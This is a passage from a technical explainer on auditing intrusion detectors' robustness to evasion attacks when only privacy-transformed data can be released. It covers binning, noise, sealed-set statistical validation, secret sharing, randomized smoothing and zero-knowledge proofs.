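The published accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks XGBoost still caught. If 80% of the CICIDS test records were benign and the model classified them all correctly, an accuracy of 84.29% would mean that it caught about 21% of the altered attacks. If 84% were benign, the same accuracy would mean that it caught about 2%. On IoT23, XGBoost's accuracy fell to 46.24%, so correctly classified benign records made up at most that share of the test set. Accuracy can fall further on IoT23 than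 on CICIDS, so the two drops are not comparable.

Macro F1 falls when a detector mistakes one type of attack for another, even though the detector still raises an alarm. Recall on attacks as a whole would avoid this problem, but the paper does not report it.

### Testing the explanations

Vitorino and colleagues suggest that the tree models' higher scores under attack on IoT23 could come from the random numbers the attacks use. They report one score for each model and version of the data, without repeated runs or error bars, so their results cannot confirm this.

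A rough calculation makes it doubtful that luck explains the 13.74-point rise in XGBoost's accuracy under attack on IoT23. If luck affected each record separately, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of at most 0.7 points, even with only 10,000 test records. Luck could explain the result only if it affected many records at once. Larger swings do occur. In the botnet tests by Simonetto and colleagues, the score varied by 4.7 points either way over five runs. If that is a standard deviation and applies here, chance alone would produce a gap of 9.6 points about one time in seven, but a gap of 20 points only about one time in 450.

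The uneven gaps between codes are a more likely cause, because they make the same attack settings allow different changes in codes and in original units. In the eight-value column used earlier, the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 have the padded codes 445, 465, 545, 575 and 755. Suppose one decision tree learns from the values and another from the codes, and each splits midway between two neighbouring values. The two trees agree on all eight records. A2PM changes a value by a fraction of the column's range, which is 80 in original units and 310 in codes.

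| Starting value | Where the tree splits | Change | Result in original units | Result in codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Between 20 and 30 | +10% of range | 28, past the split at 25 | 496, short of the split at 505 |
| 40 | Between 40 and 90 | +30% of range | 64, short of the split at 65 | 668, past the split at 665 |

The clean gap is zero in both rows, yet each attack succeeds on one version of the data and fails on the other. Vitorino and colleagues do not state a perturbation budget in original units, so their test would not have corrected for this difference.

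The owner has the bin edges, so it can check how much this matters. It would attack the SPATA-trained model by changing the original values and converting each altered record to codes just before the model classifies it. The attack would then have the same budget in both tests.

Vitorino and colleagues note that flow duration, which usually helps detect denial-of-service attacks, became one of the two most important features for the neural network on CICIDS. They also note that the original network had trouble with a small class of brute-force attacks. Both facts help explain the higher clean score, but not why the network withstood attacks better.

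Differences in scale between columns may also have affected the results. Neural networks often learn poorly when some columns have much larger numbers than others, and the paper mentions no rescaling of the original columns. SPATA gives columns in bytes and columns in seconds similar codes, which may have helped on CICIDS. Most IoT23 columns hold only zeros and ones, which get short codes, while a numerical column can get much longer ones. Conversion may therefore have made the scales less equal and the network worse. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess. The owner could test it by rescaling both versions of the data in the same way and training each network several times with different random starting weights.

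### Whether the models rely on the same features

Two models with the same score can reach it in different ways. To check for this, Vitorino and colleagues used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features that contributed to it, to rank every model's features. They report how far each of the original model's top ten features moved in the ranking after conversion. The table shows how many stayed in the top ten.

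| Model | CICIDS (77 features) | IoT23 (24 features) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6 | 9 |
| LightGBM | 6 | 9 |
| Neural network | 3 | 7 |
| Expected from a random ranking | 1.3 | 4.2 |

Overall, 40 of the 60 features stayed, which supports the paper's statement that most did. But on CICIDS only half stayed, and the neural network kept just three.

Two rows of the published rankings are also inconsistent. For LightGBM on CICIDS, the features originally ranked third and eighth both end up 19th. For the neural network on IoT23, the features originally ranked second and eighth both end up second. Unless the features tied, at least one entry in each row is wrong, so the counts of six and seven could each be off by one.

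LightGBM's clean macro F1 on CICIDS was 99.91% with both the original and the converted data, but the original model's third most important feature, the variation in the size of response packets, fell to about 19th place after conversion. Vitorino and colleagues acknowledge that the converted data may misrepresent how the model behaves. Without comparing the two versions, an auditor who used the converted data to decide which features to attack would probably have neglected one that the original model depended on.

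Rankings like these also do not show where the decision boundary is. The same feature can rank first for two models whose predictions change at different values of it.

### Boundaries inside a bin

Bins can hide a decision boundary. At one level, the values 30 and 40 in the eight-value column share the code 5, which covers 22.31 to 45.19. Suppose the deployed model reports an attack for any value above 35. It labels 30 benign and 40 an attack, but the release shows the same code for both. With a budget of six, an intruder can lower 40 to 34 and evade the model. The code stays at 5, so the auditor cannot request that change.

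The release can also create an error that the model does not make. In a query test, an owner that converts code 5 to its midpoint, 33.75, will get the verdict "benign" for the record whose real value is 40. The auditor would count this as a miss before any attack. In a replacement test, three benign rows and one attack row would have the same code, so the new model would probably label them all benign and miss the same record.

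A second level gives the values 30 and 40 different codes, 54 and 57, so the auditor can now see that the verdict changes somewhere between them, but not where. A model that switches at 31 and a model that switches at 38 give the same answers for 30 and 40, yet an intruder has to lower 40 by nine to evade the first and by only two to evade the second. This is why near-lossless codes can preserve a model's score on clean data without preserving its score under attack.

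Bins can also make a model look less robust than it is, because one step between codes may be larger than the budget allows. Suppose the deployed model reports an attack above 23, the budget is still six, and the auditor starts from an attack record with the value 30. The model withstands every permitted change, since evading it takes a cut of seven. Moving down one code, from 5 to 4, looks like the smallest possible change in the released data, but it lowers the value to 16.2, the midpoint of code 4, which is a cut of 13.8. An auditor who doesn't check the budget in original units will report a failure caused by a change larger than the budget allows.

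For bins of equal width $w$, moving a value to the midpoint of the next bin changes it by

$$\frac{w}{2}\ \text{ to }\ \frac{3w}{2},$$

depending on where in its own bin the value started. A budget smaller than $w/2$ therefore never covers such a step. For the toy detector's opened connections, a full first-level bin is about 15 connections wide, so the smallest step of this kind is 7.6 connections and the budget is three. If the owner picks the closest value in the next bin instead of the midpoint, and the values are evenly spread, about 20% of records can reach the bin below within the budget.

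Hidden boundaries raise the attacked score and oversized steps lower it, so the two errors can cancel. An auditor might then report a correct score but misidentify which records are vulnerable.

The SPATA experiment used eight levels for CICIDS, so it does not show how large these errors are in a coarse release. The owner has to measure the gaps at the depth it plans to release.

### Discretisation as a defence

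Researchers have also used bins deliberately, to make classifiers harder to fool. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, explains that if a system rounds its inputs to ten levels between 0 and 1, then 0.72 and 0.75 become the same input, so a change from one to the other cannot affect the answer. One such defence reduces the number of colours in an image. Another, thermometer encoding, turns each value into a row of ones followed by zeros, so that at ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

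These defences did well at first, partly because the attacks were weak. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, and rounding the input removes any useful gradient because the rounded value stays constant and then jumps as the input changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this by keeping the rounding when they calculated the model's output and replacing it with a smooth function when they calculated the gradient.

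On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under the attack that the encoding's developers designed. The new attack cut this to 1% with half the budget and to 0% with the full budget. The developers also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut that to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, of which they broke six completely and one partly.

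Their warning signs are useful in any robustness audit. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is at fault. An attack is also suspect if it uses gradients and misses failures that random search finds, or if a larger budget brings no more successes. ZOO's complete failure against the CatBoost detector is therefore a reason to doubt ZOO before concluding that the detector is robust.

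HopSkipJump and A2PM do not use gradients, so this exact problem cannot explain the 20-point gap in the SPATA experiment. But models trained on binned data can differ from the originals for another reason. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) reduced the colour levels in CIFAR-10 and used the stronger type of attack throughout. They tested a network trained on the original images, then trained it further on the reduced ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

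| Levels per colour | Clean, original training | Attacked, original training | Clean, retrained | Attacked, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (unreduced) | 95.01 | 4.20 | – | – |
| 32 | 94.40 | 4.51 | 94.81 | 6.10 |
| 16 | 92.71 | 6.72 | 94.22 | 13.84 |
| 8 | 83.66 | 9.12 | 92.27 | 28.13 |
| 2 | 38.30 | 18.05 | 80.38 | 46.44 |

The retrained network more closely resembles a replacement model. With eight levels, its clean accuracy was less than three points below the unreduced network's, but its accuracy under attack was 24 points higher. An auditor who compared only clean accuracy would have accepted it as a good substitute.

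The bins removed most of the changes. The attack could alter each colour value by two on a scale from 0 to 255. Eight levels are about 36 units apart, so if the values were evenly spread, only about 11% would be close enough to an edge to cross it. With 32 levels the figure is about 49%, and most of the protection disappeared. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which wider bins stop more small changes but lose more information.

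They also tried levels chosen to fit the data, which is closer to what SPATA does, and still found little benefit on complex images. The method worked well on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white and so lie far from any boundary between levels. Binary columns should behave like those pixels, while traffic counts are more like the pixels in photographs.

The effect varied by model. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 45.50% under a larger attack with all 256 levels and 46.89% after retraining with eight levels. Binning therefore inflated the weaker network's score but hardly changed the stronger one's. In an audit that compares several models, this could narrow the differences between their scores or reverse their ranking.

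These defences protect a system only if it rounds its inputs before classifying them. The operator's detector uses raw connection counts, so any robustness that comes from the bins applies only to the replacement model.

### Noise and the robustness radius

If the owner adds noise instead of binning, a formula can give a minimum for how often the deployed model's verdict will stay the same. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Zheng and Hu, 2026) studies the case where people add noise to their own records before sending them to a classifier. Under local differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ limits how well anyone can tell one possible original record from another using the noisy one.

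The formula uses the model's robustness radius at a record, $\theta$. This is the largest distance by which every feature can change at once without any change in the verdict, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the noise on every feature stays within $\theta$, the verdict stays the same. For Laplace noise with scale $1/\varepsilon$, added separately to each of $d$ features,

$$\Pr[\text{same verdict}]\;\ge\;\big(1-e^{-\theta\varepsilon}\big)^{d}.$$

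For one feature, a radius of 0.3 and $\varepsilon=2$, the right-hand side is $1-e^{-0.6}$, or about 45% (Zheng and Hu print 0.46). Guaranteeing 80% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.4, slightly above the 5.2 in the paper. At the same radius and $\varepsilon=2$ per feature, the guarantee falls to 20% for two features and 2% for five, and the total privacy loss for five is $\varepsilon=10$.

Noise also changes the verdicts of fragile models more often. With one feature and $\varepsilon=10$, a model with a radius of 0.3 keeps its verdict at least 95% of the time, and one with a radius of 0.1 keeps it at least 63% of the time. Two models with the same clean score on the original table could therefore have quite different clean gaps on a noisy release.

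The error also depends on the type of noise. Zheng and Hu also consider a method that draws most of its outputs from a narrow band around the true value. At $\varepsilon=2$, they calculate that its outputs fall within 0.3 of the true value 86% of the time, nearly twice as often as with Laplace noise. An owner could use such comparisons to choose a method before a release.

The formula gives a lower limit that can be far below the true probability. Record C in the toy table has a sum of 65, and its verdict stays the same as long as neither count falls by 1.67 connections or more. On a scale of 0 to 100 connections, that is a radius of about 0.017. At $\varepsilon=1$, the formula guarantees only a 0.03% chance of the same verdict. The actual chance is about 51% if impossible values are not cut off, because noise that raises the counts doesn't change the verdict.

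Zheng and Hu reduce this problem by allowing each feature a different amount of room in each direction. They tested the refined version on medical and banking records with two noisy features, and the calculated figures were often close to those from 2,000 random trials, especially for logistic regression. The figures matched much less closely for a neural network with 49 noisy pixels as input. They would probably also match poorly for a traffic table with 65 numerical columns.

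An auditor also cannot use the radius as an attacked score. When the model's formula is unknown, Zheng and Hu estimate the radius by querying the model at random points around a record (about 18,000 in one example) and allow a small share of wrong answers. Random points can easily miss a narrow region that an attack would find.

### What to report

The owner and the auditor need several measures, because each one misses errors that another can catch.

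| Measure | How to calculate it | Result in the SPATA experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gap | Clean score with the release minus clean score with the original table | 1.8 points on average, ignoring signs |
| Attacked gap | The same difference between attacked scores | 7.7 points on average, ignoring signs |
| Agreement in model ranking | Share of model pairs that keep the same order under attack | 5 of 6 pairs |
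| Overlap of vulnerable records | Records that are vulnerable in both tests, divided by records that are vulnerable in either | Not reported |
| Attacks that still work in original units | Share of successful adversarial examples from the release that, once converted back, are valid, within budget and still fool the deployed model | Not reported |

The parties should give the signed gaps for each model, since an average can hide a result like the 20 points on CICIDS. Belgodere and colleagues use a related measure that is easy to confuse with these gaps, the drop from a model's clean score to its attacked score. The drop describes one model and does not compare a release with its source. For XGBoost on IoT23, the drop was 55.9 points on the original data and 46.0 on the converted data, while the attacked gap was 9.6.

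An audit should report scores alongside rankings. On IoT23, XGBoost and LightGBM also swapped places before any attack, but they were only 0.02 points apart on the original data, so that swap means nothing. Changes in ranking also depend on the metric. When the models were ranked by accuracy under attack, XGBoost and LightGBM kept their order, and XGBoost overtook the neural network instead.

For the overlap, let $V_o$ be the set of records that the model classifies correctly until an attack on the original table succeeds, and $V_t$ the corresponding set for the release. Then

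$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|V_o\cap V_t|}{|V_o\cup V_t|}.$$

Some overlap occurs by chance. If each test finds 38 vulnerable records out of 400, two random lists would share between three and four records on average, an overlap of about 5%. If each test finds 360, the overlap is at least 80% whatever the lists contain. So the parties should also report the size of both lists.

The two replacement rules tried earlier on the toy table show why overlap is not enough. The column headings give when each rule reports an attack. Only record C is vulnerable for the deployed detector.

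| Measure | Counts add up to more than 30 | More than seven refused |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gap | +17 points | +17 points |
| Attacked gap | +33 points | +17 points |
| Overlap of vulnerable records | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Attacks that still work on the deployed detector | None found | 0 of 1 |

The second rule identifies the right record, so its overlap is perfect. But the change that fools it, three fewer refused connections, does not fool the deployed detector. The owner can detect this mistake from the share of attacks that still work, but that share does not account for failures the auditor never found, so the owner also needs the overlap.

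All these figures require repeated runs. Belgodere and colleagues audit synthetic data over several splits of the real table and can rank a generator lower if its results vary from split to split. The owner could do the same here, and train two models on the original table, changing only the random seed. If those two models' scores under attack differ by five points, a five-point gap in scores under attack between the original and transformed tables is no evidence that the transformation did any harm.

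## Confirming the findings on the original data

Owners usually measure the gaps between a release and its source on records they have already used to choose the number of levels, fix the conversion or compare trial versions. The release may look accurate on those records partly because the owner chose it for its accuracy on them. A fair check needs a **sealed set**, a sample of original records that the parties put aside before work on the release begins. They open it once, after everything else is fixed, and accept the result.

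The auditor can choose the sealed rows by position, using a random seed, before anyone opens the file. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) reserved 5,706 of 19,020 telescope records this way. The operator then has to calculate SPATA's bin edges and train any replacement model without the sealed rows. The deployed detector must not have learned from them either. If it trained on all of September's traffic, the sealed set has to come from October. Nobody could have tuned the release to traffic that did not yet exist, and the operator can still include every September record in the release, as agreed. However, October's traffic may differ from September's.

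Splitting an old table again with a new seed is not enough to confirm a finding. Mahato and Dhungana did this with data on credit-card defaults and found that all 6,000 new test records had already appeared in their pilot study. They therefore claim no guarantee for that result.

The operator or a third party can run the test. A third party that holds the only key to an encrypted copy of the sealed set can also keep anyone from opening it early.

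### Fixing losses and limits

ProxyGuard is a statistical procedure for testing whether a model developed on substitute data works well enough on the population of interest. Before opening the sealed set, the parties write down one or more losses, which are numbers that measure how badly a model did on one record. For each loss, they also fix its smallest and largest possible values and a limit on its average.

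A requirement can be absolute or relative. An absolute requirement limits the average loss of the model trained on the release. A relative one compares that model, $f_{\text{rel}}$, with a model trained on the original table, $f_{\text{orig}}$, on the same original record $z_i$:

$$D_i=\ell(f_{\text{rel}},z_i)-\ell(f_{\text{orig}},z_i).$$

Both models are evaluated on the same records, and a difficult record tends to raise both losses, so much of that variation cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. But two equally bad models also have an average difference of zero, so an audit may need requirements on both the difference and the losses themselves.

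The average on the sealed set is only an estimate, so the procedure calculates an upper confidence bound. It validates a release if the upper bound is below the limit for every requirement, and reports a violation if a corresponding lower bound is above the limit for any requirement. Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

### Correcting for the number of releases tried

Suppose the operator makes 20 trial releases and keeps any whose average losses are below the limits. If a release's true loss is exactly at a limit, its measured average will fall below that limit about half the time by chance. With 20 independent releases of this kind, at least one is almost certain to look acceptable.

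Mahato and Dhungana simulated this search 5,000 times with 20 candidates, all invalid, and three requirements. Simple thresholds accepted at least one invalid candidate in every trial. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level did so in 44.0% of trials, and Holm's correction reduced this to 1.94%.

Holm's method orders the candidates by their p-values, starting with the smallest. A p-value measures how surprising the results would be if the release did not meet its requirements, so a small one is good evidence for the release. With 20 candidates and a total error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value has to be at most 5%/20, or 0.25%, the next at most 5%/19, and so on until one fails. Each candidate's p-value is the largest of the p-values for its requirements, so a good result on one requirement cannot make up for a poor result on another.

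The correction has to count every candidate the owner tested on the sealed set, including the ones it discarded. An owner that uses other data to choose one release, and tests only that release on the sealed set, needs no correction.

### One good release or a reliable method

An owner that generates a new synthetic table every month may want to know how often its generator produces an acceptable one, which validating a single table cannot show. Mahato and Dhungana define a method's reliability as the probability that a new release meets every requirement, and they estimate it from many independent releases. At the error rate they use, they need at least 17 releases to show that reliability is above 80%, even if every release passes.

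Their tests on a table of rice grains show the difference. They made 40 releases with a neural generator, retraining it for 200 rounds each time. All 40 passed, which put the method's reliability at 85% or more. With only 80 rounds of training, 65 of 120 releases passed. An owner could pick one of those 65 and truthfully call it validated, but the evidence was too weak to show that the method met the 75% target.

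ProxyGuard can also estimate reliability without validating any particular release. It calculates the share of releases that score below a stricter cutoff on the sealed set, takes a lower confidence bound on that share, and subtracts an allowance for bad releases that scored well by chance. In one simulation of a method with 95% reliability, this approach showed in 64.2% of trials that reliability was above 80%, compared with 5.6% for validating each release. When the evidence about each release was stronger, validating them individually worked as well or better. The parties have to choose an approach before they open the sealed set.

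The owner should make these repeated draws in-house, because publishing thirty separate runs of a private generator at $\varepsilon=5$ would add up to $\varepsilon=150$ under the simplest accounting. SPATA is deterministic, so it does not need repeated draws. The operator needs next month's logs to find out whether SPATA will also work on them.

### Results on real tables

Mahato and Dhungana also screened three simple transformations on ten public datasets. They added 10% noise to the numerical values, coarsened columns into quartiles, or masked 20% of the features. For each of the 30 cases, they compared a logistic regression trained on the transformed data with one trained on the original data.

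| Dataset | Test records | Validated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | 30,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Bank Marketing | 9,043 | 2 | 1 |
| Adult income | 6,513 | 1 | 2 |
| Taiwan credit-card default | 6,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Six smaller datasets | 54 to 1,443 each | 0 | 18 |

Seven cases were validated, 23 were unresolved and none showed a violation. The results closely follow the number of test records, so many unresolved cases may have had too little data. The published counts combine the three transformations, so they do not show whether coarsening did better than noise. Mahato and Dhungana treat the screen as descriptive and offer no guarantee.

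A test with a properly sealed set did find a clear failure. The task was to tell spam from legitimate emails. A model trained on the source data had an AUC of 0.899. Models trained on 30 differentially private synthetic tables at $\varepsilon=5$ averaged 0.535, little better than guessing, and all 30 tables violated two of the six requirements. The generator used only 12 of the 57 features because a run with all of them took too long, so a generator that used more features might have done better.

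All these losses measure prediction on unaltered records, not robustness. The SPATA version of CICIDS would probably have passed a test based on them with the neural network, even though its gap under attack was 20 points.

### Registering attack success as a loss

ProxyGuard already includes a loss for membership inference attacks, and the same approach works for robustness. For each sealed attack record $i$, let $e_i^{\text{orig}}$ be 1 if the deployed model misses the record before or after a direct attack within the budget, and 0 otherwise. Let $e_i^{\text{rel}}$ be the corresponding result from the test that uses the release. The paired difference is

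$$D_i=e_i^{\text{orig}}-e_i^{\text{rel}},$$

which is −1, 0 or 1. Its average is the share of failures that the release leads the auditor to miss, minus the share that it wrongly adds. The parties could register a limit of 0.10, meaning that the release may overstate the share of attacks caught by less than ten points.

In the toy table, the deployed detector fails on records C and E but not on D and F. The replacement that reports an attack when the two counts add up to more than 30 fails on none of the four. The differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5, far above the limit.

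Missed and false failures can cancel out in this average, so the parties can also register $|D_i|$, which is 1 whenever the two tests disagree about a record.

The operator's contract sets an absolute pass mark, under which the classifier must still flag at least 90% of attack records after the attack. The table applies an exact binomial test, which Mahato and Dhungana use for losses that are either 0 or 1, to three possible results on 400 sealed records.

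| Still flagged | Simple threshold | Test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 371 of 400 (92.8%) | Pass | Validated |
| 361 of 400 (90.3%) | Pass | Unresolved |
| 342 of 400 (85.5%) | Fail | Violation |

The contract should state which party bears the risk of an unresolved result. If the operator must prove that its detector is robust, 361 is not enough.

### How many records the test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size without any assumption about the shape of the losses. If each loss is between $a$ and $b$ and the observed average is a margin $m$ below its limit, the test validates the requirement with error rate $\delta$ once

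$$n\;\ge\;\frac{(b-a)^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2m^2}.$$

For a paired difference between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is $4\times 3.00/0.005$, or about 2,400 records.

| Test | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Paired difference, margin 0.05, one release | 2,397 |
| The same, with 20 releases and the strictest Holm threshold | 4,794 |
| Paired difference, margin 0.02, one release | 14,979 |
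| Loss between 0 and 1, margin 0.05, one release | 600 |

These figures use the observed margin, which the parties do not know in advance. If the true margin is 0.05, the observed one will be smaller about half the time. A cautious formula from Mahato and Dhungana gives about 9,600 records for a 95% chance of validating such a release.

Fewer records may be enough if the original and release-based tests rarely disagree, because ProxyGuard's default bound uses the measured variance of the losses. If the tests disagree on 10% of records, about 850 records are enough for an observed margin of 0.05. If they disagree on nearly all records, this bound requires about 3,600, which is more than Hoeffding's bound requires. The parties therefore have to choose the bound in advance too.

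All 2,400 records have to be attack records, because the loss measures missed attacks. If 1% of the logs are attacks, a random sample would need 240,000 rows to include 2,400 attacks, so sampling the attack records directly is better. Rare types of attack need their own quotas. Mahato and Dhungana simulated a requirement about a group that made up 2% of the population. With a random sample of 1,000 records, which included about 20 from the group, the test never validated a method that met the requirement. With 500 records from the group, it validated the method every time.

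### Keeping the attack separate from the sealed records

The calculation assumes that the records are independent of each other and of every choice made before the test. Traffic logs can easily violate the first assumption. An hour-long scan produces 60 rows for one machine, and they may all be nearly identical. If 2,400 rows come from 40 scans, the test has closer to 40 independent observations than 2,400. The operator should sample one row from each attack, even if that leaves only a few hundred. With 400 rows, the observed difference would have to be about 12 points below its limit.

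Tuning the attack on the sealed records violates the other assumption. HopSkipJump may search around each sealed record, because that search is part of the test. But if the auditor tries several step sizes, query limits or attacks on these records and reports whichever works best, the success rate will partly reflect luck. The auditor should fix these settings, including the ranges that A2PM learns from data, using development records.

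In another simulation, also with 20 invalid candidates, Mahato and Dhungana accepted the most promising one 43.46% of the time when they retested it on the same records, compared with 3.08% on fresh records. An auditor who tunes the attack on the same records makes the detector look weaker than it is, while an owner who selects the release for agreement on those records makes the release look more accurate than it is.

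The operator will also want to repair any failures that the test finds. Once it has used the sealed records to do so, it needs new ones for the next test. Repeated audits need a stricter threshold as well, even with new records each time. In ten rounds at a fixed 5% level, Mahato and Dhungana's simulation accepted an invalid candidate 27.1% of the time. They reduced this to 3.0% by using the level

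$$\alpha_t=\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2t^2}$$

in round $t$. For monthly audits with $\alpha=5\%$, the level is 3.0% in the first month and 0.02% in the twelfth, so later releases need much stronger evidence to pass.

### Running the attack on the owner's premises

If the owner has to attack the original records anyway, the parties may not need a transformed release. The simplest alternative is for the auditor to bring the code to the owner's premises. The owner loads the sealed records onto a machine without a network connection, the auditor watches the run, and both check the output before it leaves the room.

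This route is the only one fast enough for a long search. The operator's specification allows 40,000 queries for each of 400 records, repeated five times, or 80 million classifications. At 10,000 classifications a second, which is plausible for a small tabular model, the search would take a little over two hours.

Secure hardware can reduce the trust this requires. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program, so the auditor can check remotely that the agreed code ran. If the program includes fingerprints of the model and table in its output, the auditor can check those too. The code runs at close to normal speed, but both parties have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The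 signature also cannot show that the table contains genuine traffic.

### Computing on secret-shared data

Cryptography can replace some of this trust, but it makes the computation slower. In secret sharing, the owner splits every number into random-looking parts and gives each part to a different party. For example, 28 can become 913, 402 and 713, which add up to 2,028, or 28 if the parties keep only the last three digits. No single part reveals anything about the 28. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, which is slow.

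Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, use this technique in Arc, a system for auditing models whose data and parameters stay secret. Their main concern is that an owner could train on one table and enter a cleaner one for the audit. Arc therefore produces a receipt at training time with cryptographic commitments to the data and the model, which hide both but prevent the owner from changing them. When a client receives a prediction, Arc also commits to the input and the prediction. The client can later use the receipt to request an audit, which reveals only the result of the agreed audit function.

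Arc checks that the owner has entered the same data again by treating the numbers as coefficients of a polynomial and evaluating it at a random point. Suppose the owner committed to record C, with counts of 28 and 9, and later enters 25 and 9. At the point 10, the original gives $28\times10+9\times10^2=1{,}180$ and the altered record gives 1,150, so the check fails. In practice the numbers are far larger, and a random mask hides the value of the polynomial.

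The check takes little time compared with training. Lycklama and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult income data, split among three parties. On a local network, with parties that follow the protocol, training took two minutes and the check added 4.8 seconds. Over a slower long-distance connection, with protection against parties that cheat, training took 2.1 days and the check 2.2 minutes. Using ordinary hashing instead of the polynomial check would have added almost 24 hours.

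The operator would have to adopt Arc before training its detector, or add a separate cryptographic proof that it trained the model as claimed. In the three-party protocols that Lycklama and colleagues timed, two parties could also collude to reconstruct the data. For example, the auditor and the customer could do so if they and the operator each held one part.

### Randomized smoothing

Arc does not search for adversarial examples. Its robustness check uses randomized smoothing, which Lycklama and colleagues adapted from a system that computes on encrypted data. The check adds normally distributed noise to a record $n$ times, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and classifies each noisy copy. To certify the verdict within a straight-line distance $R$, it tests whether the probability of getting the same verdict is at least

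$$\tau=\Phi(R/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$.

For the toy detector with $\sigma=3$, a record passes at a radius of three connections if it keeps its verdict in at least 84.1% of noisy copies. This radius covers every change that totals three connections. Record D passes easily. Record C correctly fails, at 77.2%, because opening three fewer connections evades the detector. Record F also fails, at 81.4%, although no valid change within the budget evades the detector. The noisy copies include impossible records with more refusals than connections.

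The check can also pass a model that an attacker could fool. It certifies a smoothed classifier, which returns the most common label across many noisy copies of a record, whereas the operator's detector classifies each record once. Suppose the detector labels machines with exactly 27 opened connections as benign. Few noisy copies of a typical attack record would reveal this flaw, but an intruder with 28 connections could evade detection by opening one fewer. The certificate would apply to the detector only if the operator also used smoothing in service.

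Nearly all the computing time goes to the $n$ classifications. At a radius of two connections, record C should pass, since the required probability falls to 74.8%. This is only slightly below 77.2%, so the check needs about 3,300 noisy copies to have a 95% chance of passing at 95% confidence. Checking 400 similar records would therefore take 1.3 million classifications. If each took a tenth of a second on secret-shared data, the check would take about a day and a half, and the operator's attack, which needs 80 million queries, would take about three months.

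### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes model certification as a provider proving that a hidden model has some property on a given test dataset. The test dataset is part of the public statement, so the proof protects the model but not the test records.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) applies such proofs to robustness. Its system, PANDA, proves that a neural network gives the same verdict for every input in which no feature has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ (again a distance, not the privacy parameter). PANDA uses an existing method, CROWN, which calculates a worst case instead of searching for one. For the toy detector, record C's sum of 65 can fall by at most $3\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon=1$ it stays at 62 or above and the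 verdict cannot change. A neural network also contains curved functions, so CROWN encloses each curve between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the layers.

Finding good lines takes a lot of computation, so PANDA does that outside the proof and proves only that the lines are valid. For the common S-shaped curves, checking four points is enough, because the gap between a line and the curve can be smallest only at the ends of the interval or where their slopes match, which happens at most twice.

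| Network | Time to prove one record | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, layers of 8 and 2 neurons | 34.89 s | 1.21 s | 4 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 2.9 million parameters | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |

Proofs for 400 records would take just under four hours on a single processor core for the small network and 25 hours for the large one. These timings leave out the step that makes the proofs zero-knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues expect to increase the time by only a small constant factor. The figures for the Adult network come from one test.

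PANDA works only for neural networks, so it cannot certify a detector built from decision trees. Its proof also applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers. If CROWN cannot certify a record, the model may still be robust on that record, because the bounds are conservative. Like randomized smoothing, the proof covers impossible records as well as possible ones.

For the operator, the main obstacle is that the tested record is public. One way around this is to test records from the customer's own machines, since the customer already knows that traffic. Zhong and colleagues also describe two systems developed at about the same time. SecureCROWN uses a two-party computation to hide both the record and the model, but it assumes that the server follows the protocol, requires heavy communication and handles only one type of activation function. Azkaban guarantees that rounding does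 not invalidate the result, whereas PANDA checks this only by experiment, but Azkaban's proofs are larger and slower to produce.

### When to do without a release

| Route | When it is better than a transformed release |
|---|---|
| Attack code on the owner's premises | The customer wants an attacked score for one deployed model, and the auditor can supervise the run |
| Secure hardware | The auditor cannot be present, or does not trust the owner to run the agreed code |
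| Secret-shared data | Several organisations trained a model together and cannot show each other their records, and the check needs few classifications |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model is a secret neural network but the test records are not confidential |

A release is more useful when the auditor does not yet know what to attack. An auditor who can examine the data may notice, for example, that one type of attack closely resembles normal traffic, and write an attack that exploits this. Code that returns only a score gives the auditor much less information. A release is also the only option in this group when the owner will not let anyone run code against the deployed model, but the auditor can then test only a replacement for that model.

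The operator has already agreed to an owner-run test, so it should run it on its own premises with sealed records from October. The customer will then get a score for the deployed detector under attack, even if the privacy tests rule out a detailed release.
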